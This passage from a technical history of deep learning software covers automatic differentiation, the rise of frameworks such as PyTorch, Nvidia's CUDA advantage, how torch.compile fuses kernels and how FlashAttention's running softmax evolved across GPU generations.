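With fast kernels, researchers still had to do the calculus. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error. For each weight, the program needs the derivative of the error, or how fast the error changes as that weight increases. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, so each training step needs about that many derivatives.

The chain rule gives the derivative of a long calculation by multiplying the derivatives of its steps. Take a network with one weight, w = 3, and an input, x = 2. It makes a prediction p by multiplying them, and its error E is the squared distance from the right answer, 10:

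p = w × x = 6

E = (p − 10)² = 16

Working backwards from the error:

dE/dp = 2 × (p − 10) = −8

dp/dw = x = 2

dE/dw = −8 × 2 = −16

So a small rise in w lowers the error by about 16 times the size of the rise. For example, raising w from 3 to 3.001 lowers the error from 16 to 15.984. A training program would take a larger step in the same direction, say to 3.16, which lowers the error to 13.5.

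Automatic differentiation applies this procedure to a whole program. As the network runs forwards, the framework records each operation and keeps the values needed for its derivative, here x and p. It then goes through the record in reverse, multiplying as it goes and reusing each intermediate result for everything that came before it. If x were the output of an earlier layer, the same −8 would also give the derivative for x (−8 × 3 = −24), and the calculation could continue into that layer. One backward pass therefore gives all 61 million derivatives, with about twice the computation of running the network forwards. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would take 61 million runs.

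Krizhevsky's program already passed derivatives backwards from layer to layer, but he and other researchers worked out the derivative formula for each layer on paper. For example, AlexNet's last layer applies softmax, which turns 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right category. Differentiating the logarithm and the softmax separately requires a sum over all 1,000 categories for every score. If they are combined on paper first, nearly everything cancels, and the derivative for each score is its probability, minus 1 if the category is the right one. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second category is right, the derivatives are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. *cuda-convnet* has one kernel for the long method and another for the shortcut.

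Mistakes in such formulas were easy to make and hard to notice, because a network with a wrong derivative usually still learns, but less well. Krizhevsky included a test that nudged each weight of a network, recalculated the error and compared the change with what the formulas predicted. Even so, *cuda-convnet*'s project page lists a July 2012 fix for a layer that had been computing wrong derivatives near image borders.

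Theano, which appeared in 2007, removed most of this work. *AI Frameworks*, a textbook chapter on the history of these tools, credits it with introducing computational graphs, which represent a calculation as a network of operations that software can differentiate and optimise. In Theano, and later in TensorFlow and PyTorch, these are small operations such as multiplications and logarithms instead of whole layers. Researchers can combine them into a new kind of layer, and the software works out its derivatives automatically.

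Automatic differentiation is the step from cuda-convnet to PyTorch that most resembles a compiler. Unlike a library such as cuDNN, it accepts programs its developers never saw, and it produces a gradient calculation that is correct by construction. Specialists still have to write a derivative rule for each basic operation. Automatic differentiation also doesn't usually find algebraic shortcuts like the one for softmax. PyTorch's developers built that shortcut into a combined function, which users have to know to call.

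### From thousands of lines to one

The frameworks after Theano differed mainly in how they handled the graph. Google's TensorFlow (2015) originally required users to define the whole calculation before running any of it, which helped the software optimise the program and divide it among many machines. But errors were hard to trace because they appeared when the graph ran, not at the line of Python that caused them. Keras (2015) put a simpler interface on top of TensorFlow and similar frameworks. Facebook's PyTorch (2016) built the graph while the program ran, so researchers could use ordinary Python loops and inspect any value along the way. *AI Frameworks* concludes from PyTorch's success that for many applications this mattered as much as speed.

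PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* defines the network in 35 lines. It follows a slightly different design that Krizhevsky published in 2014. The first layer is `nn.Conv2d(3, 64, kernel_size=11, stride=4, padding=2)`, and all five numbers describe the network, with nothing about the GPU. Training it takes some more code and a copy of the ImageNet photographs. Anyone who only wants the result can write:

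`torchvision.models.alexnet(weights="DEFAULT")`

This downloads a 233-megabyte file of trained weights, which let the network rank the right category first for 56.5% of test images and in the top five for 79.1%.

| Tool | What the user writes to get AlexNet | Knowledge the tool replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's code (2012) | 5,000 to 6,000 lines of CUDA, C++ and Python | |
| Caffe (2013) | A text file listing the layers | GPU programming, if every layer is a standard one |
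| cuDNN (2014) | C or C++ calls for each operation, forwards and backwards | How to write a fast convolution |
| Theano, TensorFlow | Formulas in Python | How to derive and program the derivatives |
| Keras, PyTorch | About 35 lines, plus training code | How to build and debug a graph |
| PyTorch with trained weights | One line | How to train the network |

The total amount of code grew. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines of C, C++ and GPU code in PyTorch, excluding comments and blank lines. OpenNN is a rival library that advertises its small size, but the comparison with AlexNet doesn't depend on that. Even without cuDNN, which the count excludes, PyTorch's native code is more than 150 times as long as Krizhevsky's program. Thousands of programmers now maintain code that each research group would otherwise have had to write for itself in a cruder form.

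### What PyTorch's users still had to know

PyTorch's designers wrote that they would give up 10% of speed for a much simpler tool, but not 100%. *Comparing the costs of abstraction for DL frameworks* (2021) measured the loss by building ResNet-50, an image-recognition network newer than AlexNet, both in PyTorch and directly with cuDNN. On small images and small batches, the PyTorch version took almost ten times as long to run. The gap narrowed as the images or batches grew, because arithmetic then took up more of the running time.

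The direct version was faster, but on the two harder sets of images it was far less accurate than the PyTorch version, and the researchers could not establish why. While looking for the cause, they found that PyTorch was setting the network's starting weights with a recipe they describe as undocumented. Copying the recipe did not close the gap, and they concede that their own code may have had serious bugs. Either way, programmers who worked at the lower level gained speed but lost some of the expertise that PyTorch's developers had built into its defaults.

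For newcomers, the framework itself was seldom the obstacle. *Software Developers Learning Machine Learning* (Cai and Guo, 2019) reports a summer 2018 survey of 645 visitors to the website of TensorFlow.js, a version of TensorFlow that runs in web browsers. Most were software developers with little experience of machine learning. Of the 232 who described what had made it hard to learn, 42% mentioned concepts or mathematics and 6% the framework's commands or syntax. A quarter named mathematics specifically, including calculus, which the framework would have done for them. The respondents were volunteers describing what they felt they lacked, so the survey does not show that they needed it. But many wanted the framework to come with explanations of machine learning.

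A framework will run a badly designed calculation without reporting an error. For example, PyTorch's cross-entropy loss function applies softmax itself, but beginners often apply it beforehand as well. The second softmax then receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of scores of any size. With AlexNet's 1,000 categories, the highest probability it can produce is e / (e + 999), or about 0.27%. A perfect network would then have a loss of 5.9, against 6.9 for one that guesses at random. The user sees only a network that barely learns.

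Experts make such mistakes too. People who train large models on small GPUs often split a batch into parts and combine the derivatives afterwards, which should give the same result as processing the batch whole. In October 2024, developers at Unsloth, a company that makes training software, showed that several popular libraries combined the parts incorrectly for language models. The libraries averaged the error within each part and then averaged those averages. Suppose one part has 10 words with an average error of 4 and the other has 90 words with an average error of 2. The true average is 2.2, but the libraries would calculate 3, because they gave each word in the short part nine times the weight of a word in the long one. Hugging Face, which maintains Transformers, the most widely used of these libraries, fixed the bug within days. Until then, users had been training models on a slightly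 wrong objective without any warning.

PyTorch's users don't normally need to understand its lowest layer, but sometimes the fault is there. In October 2025 the researcher Elana Simon described a model that had stopped improving for no apparent reason. By reading down through the optimiser to the kernels, Simon eventually traced the problem to PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs. Two operations failed to save their results if the destination had an unusual memory layout, so part of the network had never changed during training. PyTorch's developers had already fixed the fault in newer versions, so most users never needed to learn about it.

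### Why companies gave the tools away

Google and Facebook spent heavily on frameworks and charged nothing for them. Microsoft did the same with CNTK, and Amazon backed MXNet. Spolsky's argument that companies try to make their products' complements cheap fits Google, Microsoft and Amazon well, since all three rent out computers and free software for training networks gives customers more reason to rent those computers. Google also had its own AI chips, called TPUs, and TensorFlow was the main way to program them.

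The argument fits Facebook, now Meta, less well, because it sold advertising, not computing, and a framework helps an advertising business only indirectly. A simpler explanation is that releasing the framework saved Meta work. Outside researchers found and fixed faults in software that Meta used every day, and new employees already knew how to use it.

Nvidia followed Spolsky's strategy most closely. Its cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries are free but closed-source, and they run only on Nvidia's GPUs. Free frameworks, no matter which company had paid for them, also raised demand for those GPUs because for years the frameworks ran best, and often only, on Nvidia's hardware.

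Frameworks have not made it easy to leave Nvidia, and even users who have never written a line of CUDA still depend on it. The 35 lines that define AlexNet contain nothing specific to Nvidia, and PyTorch could in principle send the same operations to any chip. But a competitor has to supply good kernels for PyTorch's 2,000-odd operations, and then keep up as researchers invent new ones. CUDA protects Nvidia mainly because Nvidia has already done much of this work.

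Nvidia captured a large share of the profit. It first released cuDNN in the fiscal year that ended in January 2015, when it earned a net profit of $0.6 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, it earned a net profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion, a margin of about 56%.

It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's success comes from CUDA, because its chips were also often the fastest available, it sells the equipment that connects thousands of them, and demand exceeded supply for long periods. But the comparison with AMD suggests that software matters. AMD's AI chips have had similar peak speeds on paper, yet AMD sold a little over $5 billion of them in 2024, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115 billion in roughly the same year. Customers and reviewers regularly blamed AMD's software for part of the difference.

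### Frameworks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early frameworks are no longer developed. The Montreal group stopped developing Theano in 2017, Facebook merged Caffe's successor into PyTorch in 2018, and the MXNet project closed in 2023. Knowing how to use one of them was a marketable skill for only a few years, but an understanding of convolution or the chain rule carried over to the next framework.

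PyTorch is now the standard choice for research and for most openly available models. In 2022, Meta handed control of it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which made it easier for competitors to rely on it and contribute. Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, announced in December 2025, supports only PyTorch, having dropped TensorFlow and JAX, Google's newer framework. TensorFlow remains in many older products. JAX is PyTorch's main rival for training very large models, particularly at Google. Keras now runs on top of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. PyTorch has also gained a compiler that can fuse kernels automatically.

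Now that frameworks are free and largely settled, companies have turned to the chips that run them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run well on TPUs, so that customers could leave Nvidia without rewriting their programs. Google had spent years encouraging those customers to use its own frameworks. Meta, one of Nvidia's largest customers, would gain cheaper chips and more bargaining power. Both companies want chips to be interchangeable, as frameworks already are. Some programmers are trying to do the same by having coding agents translate CUDA kernels for other hardware.

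## Compilers that speed up neural networks automatically

In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it, using a kernel that a specialist has already written. Since March 2023, PyTorch has also included a compiler, torch.compile, which reads a stretch of the user's program and generates new kernels for it. The user only has to add one line, `model = torch.compile(model)`. Because torch.compile is literally a compiler, it can be compared directly with FORTRAN.

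### Kernel fusion and the roofline

The compiler gets most of its speed from kernel fusion, which joins several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results need not travel to main memory and back. The roofline formula shows when this helps. It gives the shortest time in which a chip could run a kernel:

time = max(work / peak arithmetic speed, bytes / bandwidth)

Work is the number of arithmetic operations, bytes is the amount of data the kernel reads and writes, and bandwidth is the rate at which main memory can supply or accept data. A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the kernel takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

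Nvidia's A100 GPU performs about 20 trillion operations a second and moves about 2,000 gigabytes a second. A program running on it might take a one-gigabyte array of 250 million numbers, double each number, add 1, and replace negative results with 0 (a common neural network step called ReLU). In eager mode, each of the three operations runs as a separate kernel that reads a gigabyte and writes a gigabyte. A fused kernel reads each number once, performs all three operations on it, and writes only the final result.

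| | Data moved | Time for data | Time for arithmetic | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kernels | 6 GB | 3 ms | 0.04 ms | 3 ms |
| One fused kernel | 2 GB | 1 ms | 0.04 ms | 1 ms |

Fusion makes the program three times as fast without removing any arithmetic. The fused kernel could perform 80 operations on each number before arithmetic limited its speed.

Fusion does little to speed up large matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes two trillion operations, or 100 ms on this GPU, while reading both matrices and writing the result takes 0.6 ms. A separate ReLU kernel afterwards would add 0.4 ms, so fusing it into the multiplication saves only 0.4%. The saving is larger for small or thin matrices, which need less arithmetic for each number moved. Lattner (2025) says in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6* that fusing these two operations sometimes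 doubles the speed.

Faster arithmetic also makes fusion more valuable. When tensor cores perform 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the same multiplication takes 6.7 ms and the ReLU takes 0.2 ms, or 3% as long as the multiplication. The IBM 704's floating-point hardware made efficient loops more valuable in the same way.

### How torch.compile works

*PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the compiler's design. The compiler first determines what the program calculates. Python translates every function into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for its interpreter. Just before a function runs, a component called TorchDynamo reads the bytecode one instruction at a time and records each PyTorch operation in a graph. In place of the real arrays, it uses stand-ins that have a size and a number type but no contents.

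Earlier tools were less reliable at this step. One, torch.jit.trace, ran the program on an example and recorded the operations. If the program contained an `if`, the recording included only the branch that the example took, so it could silently give wrong answers for other inputs. Another, torch.jit.script, translated the Python source but supported only part of the language. It worked on 36 of 80 models that Ansel and colleagues took from open-source projects, while TorchDynamo worked on 74.

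TorchDynamo also follows only one branch, but it records guards, the conditions under which its graph is valid, such as array sizes and the values of ordinary Python variables. When the program calls the function again, PyTorch checks the guards and reuses the compiled code if they hold. If they fail, it compiles another version.

For training, the compiler next builds a second graph that calculates the derivatives. Because it has both graphs before anything runs, it can select which intermediate results to store for the backward pass and which to recalculate. Recalculating 2x + 1, for example, can be faster than reading a stored copy.

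A second component, TorchInductor, turns the graphs into kernels. It breaks complicated operations into simpler ones (for example, log₂(x) becomes log(x) × 1.4427) and then expresses them as loops built from 54 basic operations. It lists the memory locations each loop reads and writes, and uses these lists to find pairs of loops it can safely join. It ranks the pairs partly by how much memory traffic joining them would save, joins the best ones, and repeats the search until no pairs remain. It cannot join two loops if, for example, one writes an array from front to back and the other reads it from back to front.

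TorchInductor then writes GPU kernels in Triton, a Python-based language from OpenAI. In CUDA, a programmer describes what a single thread does. In Triton, the programmer describes what happens to a block of data, and Triton's compiler divides the work among threads. The fused example would look roughly like this:

```
@triton.jit
def fused(x_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
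    x = tl.load(x_ptr + i, mask=i < n)
    y = tl.maximum(x * 2 + 1, 0.0)
    tl.store(out_ptr + i, y, mask=i < n)
```

With 1,024 numbers in a block, the GPU runs this program 244,141 times, once for each block. The last block has only 640 numbers, and the mask stops the program from reading or writing past the end of the array. Triton saves more effort when threads have to share results. In OpenAI's example, softmax, CUDA threads working on the same row of a matrix have to synchronise explicitly, while a Triton program loads the whole row and handles it like an ordinary array.

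The best block size depends on the chip and the array, so TorchInductor can time several versions of a kernel on the user's GPU and keep the fastest. For matrix multiplication, it can also compare cuBLAS and CUTLASS with Triton templates that PyTorch's developers partly wrote by hand. It can also record the sequence of kernel launches as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays without waiting for Python to start each kernel.

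### XLA, TVM and MLIR

Several neural network compilers are older than torch.compile. Google built XLA for its TPUs, and JAX has depended on it from the start, so JAX's users have to write code that XLA can handle, whereas torch.compile has to handle models written without a compiler in mind. TVM, which began at the University of Washington in about 2016, generates many versions of a program and uses machine learning to predict which will be fast. Huyen, in an introduction to these compilers, reports that a month after Apple released its M1 chip, TVM's code ran almost 30% faster than code Apple's engineers had optimised by hand, although such a search can take hours or days. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers, which Chris Lattner and four colleagues began designing at Google in 2018. According to *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* (Lattner, 2025), it is now part of Triton,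 the public version of XLA and CUDA.

### How much faster the programs run

Ansel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested torch.compile on more than 180 models. On an A100 GPU, inference was on average 2.27 times as fast as in eager mode, and training was 1.41 times as fast. The researchers switched on optional optimisations and excluded compilation time.

They also turned off parts of the compiler to see which ones mattered. On one set of language models, the full compiler gave a 1.91x speedup over eager mode. Without fusion, the compiled models ran at 0.80x the speed of eager mode, because TorchInductor had broken up operations that specialists had already optimised and could not recombine them.

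Later results vary widely. ezyang (2025), in *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, a post by the PyTorch developer Edward Yang, calls speedups of 1.5 to 2 times typical. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, timed five small calculations on an Nvidia RTX A6000. They also worked out how many times a user would have to run each one before the time saved made up for the time spent compiling:

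| Calculation | Eager mode | Compiled | Speedup | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of elementwise functions | 1.101 ms | 0.134 ms | 8.21× | 1,843 |
| Normalisation and elementwise steps | 0.626 ms | 0.141 ms | 4.43× | 1,458 |
| Convolution block | 0.820 ms | 0.734 ms | 1.12× | 28,626 |
| Two-layer network | 2.154 ms | 2.142 ms | 1.01× | about 87,000 |
| Attention block | 3.140 ms | 3.150 ms | 1.00× | never |

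The roofline formula predicts this pattern. The two calculations that gained most spend their time moving data, while the two that gained nothing spend theirs in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that specialists had already tuned. Wen and colleagues used a 2024 version of PyTorch, so newer versions may do better.

Compiling can even slow down small programs. One reason, according to *Trident* (2026), is that PyTorch has to look up the right compiled version on every call, even when it replays a CUDA graph. *PassNet* (2026) puts the fixed overhead of a call at about 0.14 ms. If a calculation takes 0.5 ms and compiling makes its kernels 1.2 times as fast, the kernels save about 0.08 ms, which is less than the overhead, so the call takes longer than before. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), torch.compile slowed a set of small scientific models by a factor of up to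 4.2.

The largest gains usually combine compilation with other changes. In PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026), ten steps of reinforcement learning on a small language model originally took 446 seconds. Compilation and CUDA graphs cut this to 205 seconds, and reorganising the training data into batches then cut it to 120. Sharing compiled code between training and text generation, and capturing the whole model in one CUDA graph, reduced it to 70. Startup took 48 of those 70 seconds, so a longer run would gain more.

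### Compiled kernels against expert handwork

Eager mode is fairly easy to beat because it runs one operation at a time. A harder test is to compare the compiler with kernels that a programmer writes for a particular model.

PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* reports such a test. Helion is a newer language for writing kernels, one level above Triton. Its code looks like ordinary PyTorch with tiles added, and its compiler tries thousands of versions of each kernel. Developers at Red Hat and Meta wrote nine Helion kernels for vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. These replaced nearly all the non-attention kernels that vLLM uses to run the Qwen3 language models with 8-bit numbers. Most took a day or less each to write and check.

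The Helion kernels for normalisation and similar steps ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as torch.compile's on Nvidia's H100 GPU, and 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on the newer B200. They were also 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as vLLM's existing hand-written CUDA kernels. Part of the advantage probably came from tuning, because the team had Helion search for the best version of each kernel for each model's exact array sizes.

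Matrix multiplication was harder for Helion, whose two kernels roughly matched the speed of Nvidia's CUTLASS on the H100 but reached only 74% and 78% of it on the B200. The developers blamed Triton, which did not yet generate good matrix code for that generation of GPU. Tuning one of these kernels for 168 combinations of sizes could take a day. Because matrix multiplication takes up most of the time, the gains for a complete model were only about 5% in most tests and 9% at most.

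Other evidence suggests torch.compile's kernels can be improved. In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the Triton code that torch.compile generated for 250 test problems, while leaving calls to Nvidia's libraries unchanged. Average speed rose by 40% on the first of three groups of problems but by only 7% on the third. In 2025, ezyang wrote that torch.compile faced "stiff competition" for very large training runs from frameworks such as Megatron, whose developers implement every optimisation by hand.

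### When users have to understand the compiler

A user can add torch.compile to almost any PyTorch program and still get an answer, because the compiler leaves whatever it cannot handle to ordinary Python. PyTorch's developers call each such interruption a graph break. Suppose the earlier example applies ReLU only if s, a number that the GPU has just calculated, is positive:

```
y = x * 2 + 1
if s > 0:
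    y = torch.relu(y)
```

The value of s isn't available in advance, so the compiler compiles the first line, Python runs the branch, and the compiler then compiles the rest. The GPU has to write y to memory and read it back, so the program moves 4 GB instead of 2 GB and takes at least 2 ms instead of 1 ms. The user can avoid this by replacing the last two lines with `y = torch.where(s > 0, torch.relu(y), y)`, which calculates both possibilities and selects one inside a single kernel. Only someone who knows about fusion would understand why this version runs about twice as fast despite doing more arithmetic.

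Most of the models that Ansel and colleagues tested had no graph breaks, but 16 of the 74 working models from open-source projects had ten or more. Some causes are hard to guess. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of calling Python's `next` function on a list iterator that the program passes in. PyTorch's *Use fullgraph=True to Identify and Eliminate Graph Breaks* (2025) recommends a setting that turns every break into an error, so that users who want more speed can find and remove the breaks. *GraphMend* (2025) describes a tool that removed 73% of the graph breaks in 27 models by rewriting the programs automatically.

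A new array size may also fail a guard and trigger another compilation. When Wen and colleagues ran a program on four new sizes, compiling separately for each took 2.5 seconds in total. Compiling a single version for all sizes took 0.8 seconds, but its kernel ran 3% to 11% slower. When a program runs on many machines, each machine compiles its own copy by default. If two machines compile their copies differently, the machines can end up waiting for each other until the program fails.

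Compiled programs can also give slightly different results from eager mode. In a series of operations on 16-bit numbers, eager mode rounds after each operation, while a fused kernel may keep extra digits until the end. The fused result is usually more accurate, but someone comparing the two runs may mistake the difference for a bug. Compilers also have real bugs, and *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines those that produce wrong results without an error message.

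FORTRAN's developers explained in two pages how users could help the compiler. PyTorch's guide, *torch.compile Programming Model* (2025), has separate chapters on graph breaks, recompilation, compile time and the overhead of guards. Beginners can ignore it and accept whatever speedup they get. But after helping many users, ezyang (2024) wrote in *Ways to use torch.compile* that working out what a promised "X% faster" means for a particular project "can be quite subtle".

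### Why these compilers are harder to build than FORTRAN

Backus's group wrote its compiler for one machine, the 704, which its employer, IBM, had designed. The group also designed the language, so it could leave out whatever was too hard to translate, such as arrays with more than three subscripts. PyTorch's developers designed neither Python nor the chips. PyTorch (2026) announced that version 2.13 included 3,328 changes from 526 contributors, including work on AMD, Arm and Intel hardware. For comparison, IBM estimated that all of FORTRAN took 18 man-years, though most of the PyTorch contributors were not working on the compiler.

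The list of operations also keeps growing. *Why are ML Compilers so Hard?* draws on Warden's ten years of running neural networks on different kinds of hardware, including work on TensorFlow. An ordinary programming language has a small set of basic operations, and its designers debate for a long time before adding one. TensorFlow had more than 2,000, and researchers constantly invented more. To make a new operation fast enough for their experiments, they often wrote it directly in CUDA, sometimes merging several steps into one. The optimised code was then the only definition of the operation, and compiler developers had to work out the original mathematics from it, which Warden considered very hard.

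Leaving such an operation unchanged only partly solves the problem, because the compiler cannot fuse other operations across it. In vLLM, for example, torch.compile reduced the 16 kernels in each layer of a model to 11, but it could not fuse other operations with the matrix multiplication and attention kernels because it had to treat each of them as a fixed unit.

Lattner, who led the development of MLIR and worked on XLA at Google, adds that the number of cases multiplies. With 200 operations, there are 40,000 ordered pairs that a developer might want to fuse. Supporting five number formats on four kinds of chip raises the total to 800,000 cases, far too many to write by hand. A compiler can cover them all, but Lattner argues that XLA and TVM did so by hiding too much of the hardware. TVM was late to support tensor cores, and neither compiler worked well with newer attention kernels that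 specialists had designed for particular GPUs.

Nvidia's closed libraries make this worse. XLA and TVM could not get full speed from Nvidia's GPUs without calling those libraries, and a compiler cannot fuse other operations into a closed kernel. Lattner now runs Modular, which competes with Nvidia's software and with Triton, so he has an interest in presenting these compilers as failures. But Helion's results on the B200 support the point about new hardware. In 2025, Lattner estimated that Triton left 15% to 20% of the available performance unused, and Helion's developers found a slightly larger gap on the B200.

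Warden expected researchers to keep writing flexible prototypes and engineers to rewrite them by hand for everyday use. This is still common. According to PyTorch's developers, most reinforcement learning frameworks keep one definition of a model for training and another for generating text. But torch.compile has removed some of the obstacles Warden described. TorchDynamo can handle most ordinary Python, and TorchInductor's 54 basic operations cover hundreds of PyTorch's larger ones. One team that needed a custom 8-bit number format got fast code from the compiler without writing kernels. *Flashlight* (2025) extends the compiler to generate kernels for variants of attention, and in 2026 PyTorch's developers presented a way to compile a program once ahead of time instead of separately on every machine.

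Compilers can also avoid some of the closed kernels. PyTorch (2026) announced in September that version 2.14 can generate CUTLASS matrix kernels, fuse later operations into them, and time them against Triton's. Users get these kernels automatically, though Nvidia's specialists wrote the CUTLASS templates behind them.

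## FlashAttention and the return to lower-level GPU languages

The hand-written kernels that torch.compile normally leaves alone include those for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others. Attention is the hardest case for the compiler analogy. In 2022 researchers sped it up with FlashAttention, a method that the compilers of the time could not produce, and experts have since reworked the kernel for each new generation of Nvidia GPU. Meanwhile, makers of high-level GPU languages have begun to give programmers back control over details that those languages used to hide.

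### The table that attention writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each one, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the model compares its query with every key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives one score per key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the result is the average of all the values under those weights. With the lists stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is:

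S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

Here d is the length of each list. S and P have a row and a column for every token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of each table.

With 8,192 tokens, lists of 128 numbers and two bytes per number, Q, K, V and O take up 8 MB altogether, but S alone has 67 million cells and takes up 134 MB. The fast memory beside a GPU's arithmetic units holds a few hundred kilobytes, so the standard method writes S to main memory, reads it back for softmax, writes P and reads that back for the last multiplication. On an A100 this traffic takes 0.27 ms, while the tensor cores need only 0.11 ms for the two multiplications. A model repeats the operation many times in every layer.

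Many researchers had tried to make attention faster by approximating it. *FlashAttention* (2022), by Tri Dao and four colleagues, argues that these methods often gained little speed because their designers focused on reducing arithmetic and ignored the time spent moving data. Dao's group kept the calculation exact but avoided storing the full table of scores. Their kernel loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes a small patch of scores, uses it immediately and discards it. Training needs the scores again to compute derivatives, so the kernel recalculates them.

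*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of that length.

### The running softmax

Softmax was an obstacle to this plan. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over the whole row, so it seems to need every score in the row before it can produce any weight. In practice, programs also need the row's largest score, which they first subtract from every score because e¹⁰⁰ is already too large for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. The subtraction cancels out in the division, so the weights stay the same.

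FlashAttention uses a running softmax, which Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of Nvidia had described in 2018. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the weights so far (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values so far (o). When a new block of scores s and values v arrives, it updates all three:

m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m′)

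o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + sum of e^(s − m′) × v

Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 5 and 4, with matching values 4, 2, 3 and 5, and the kernel receives them in two blocks of two. The arithmetic is easier to follow with powers of 2 instead of e, and GPU kernels usually use powers of 2 as well, after adjusting the scores.

| | Largest score | Sum of weights | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 3 |
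| Rescaled by 2^(3 − 5) = 0.25 | 5 | 0.3125 | 0.75 |
| After the second block | 5 | 0.3125 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.8125 | 0.75 + 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.25 |

The output is 6.25 / 1.8125, or about 3.45, and the kernel computed it without needing more than two scores at a time. Processing the whole row at once gives weights of 2, 8, 32 and 16 before dividing by their sum, and the output is 200 / 58, which is the same number.

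### Why compilers did not find it

Compilers fused kernels by joining the steps of a program without changing what each step computes. This doesn't work for softmax, where one loop finds the maximum of a row and the next adds up the weights, because the second loop cannot start until the first has processed the entire row.

Fusing the two loops anyway gives a wrong answer. In the example, the first block's weights are relative to a maximum of 3 and the second block's to a maximum of 5. Adding them without rescaling gives a sum of 2.75 and a total of 8.5, so the output would be 3.09. *Neptune* (2025), which describes a research compiler, notes that existing compilers detect the dependency and reject the fusion. They are right to reject it, since the factor of 2^(3 − 5) needed to correct the result appears nowhere in the original program. A compiler can only derive that factor by algebra, from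 the rule that 2^(s − 5) equals 2^(s − 3) × 2^(3 − 5).

Compilers have always used some algebra. The FORTRAN compiler replaced multiplications with additions in code that stepped through an array. Its developers had foreseen that pattern and written a rule for it, but nobody had written one for attention.

Some research compilers now have a method for fusing attention. *Neptune* fuses loops in a way that is normally forbidden, then derives a correction term that makes the result valid. The rules in *Blockbuster, Part 1* (2025) turn plain attention into a single fused kernel, but leave handling of the maximum to a separate step. *Flashlight*, the extension of torch.compile, uses a general algebraic rule to convert ordinary softmax into a running softmax and generates one Triton kernel for all of attention.

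Compilers can derive FlashAttention, but they first did so about three years after the original, with help from developers who knew which kernel they were looking for. In everyday use, torch.compile recognises common ways of writing attention and substitutes a hand-written kernel. Compilers have derived the idea behind the first version of FlashAttention, but by 2025 the fastest versions got much of their speed from using details of particular GPUs.

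### A new version for each GPU

Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided the work better among the GPU's threads. It ran 1.7 to 3 times as fast as the original and reached 73% of the A100's peak speed. The same code ran faster on the next GPU, the H100, but reached only about a third of that chip's peak speed.

| Version | GPU | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
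| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | H100 | 335 | about 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The H100 has circuits that copy data in the background and tensor cores that can run while the rest of the program continues. FlashAttention-3 used a technique called warp specialisation to keep both in use. Its figures in the table come from Modular's handbook.

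A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. In most kernels, every warp does the same job on a different slice of the data. With warp specialisation, as Triton's *Warp Specialization* explains, different warps do different jobs. One warp fetches data, others calculate, and another stores the results. The warps pass data through buffers in fast memory, and signals mark each buffer as full or empty.

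The signals take time, and the buffers use scarce memory. The technique is barely worthwhile for a simple job. In Triton's example, which adds two arrays, it raised the speed only from 5.89 to 5.98 terabytes per second, because main memory was already the limit. Attention can gain more because its multiplications and its softmax run on different circuits and can overlap.

FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 at all. The H100's special matrix instructions are an exception to PTX's usual compatibility with later GPUs.

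### FlashAttention-4 and the slow exponential

The B200, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, more than doubled the H100's speed at matrix multiplication. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, point out that the circuits for computing exponentials did not get faster, and neither did the fast memory. Their published rates give the following times, in clock cycles, for one patch of 128 queries by 128 keys:

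| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the H100, the exponentials took less time than the multiplications, so a kernel could run both at once without the exponentials slowing it down. On the B200, the two take equally long. A kernel would need 2,048 cycles per patch to do them in turn and 1,024 to do them with perfect overlap, so any delay in the softmax now holds up the whole kernel.

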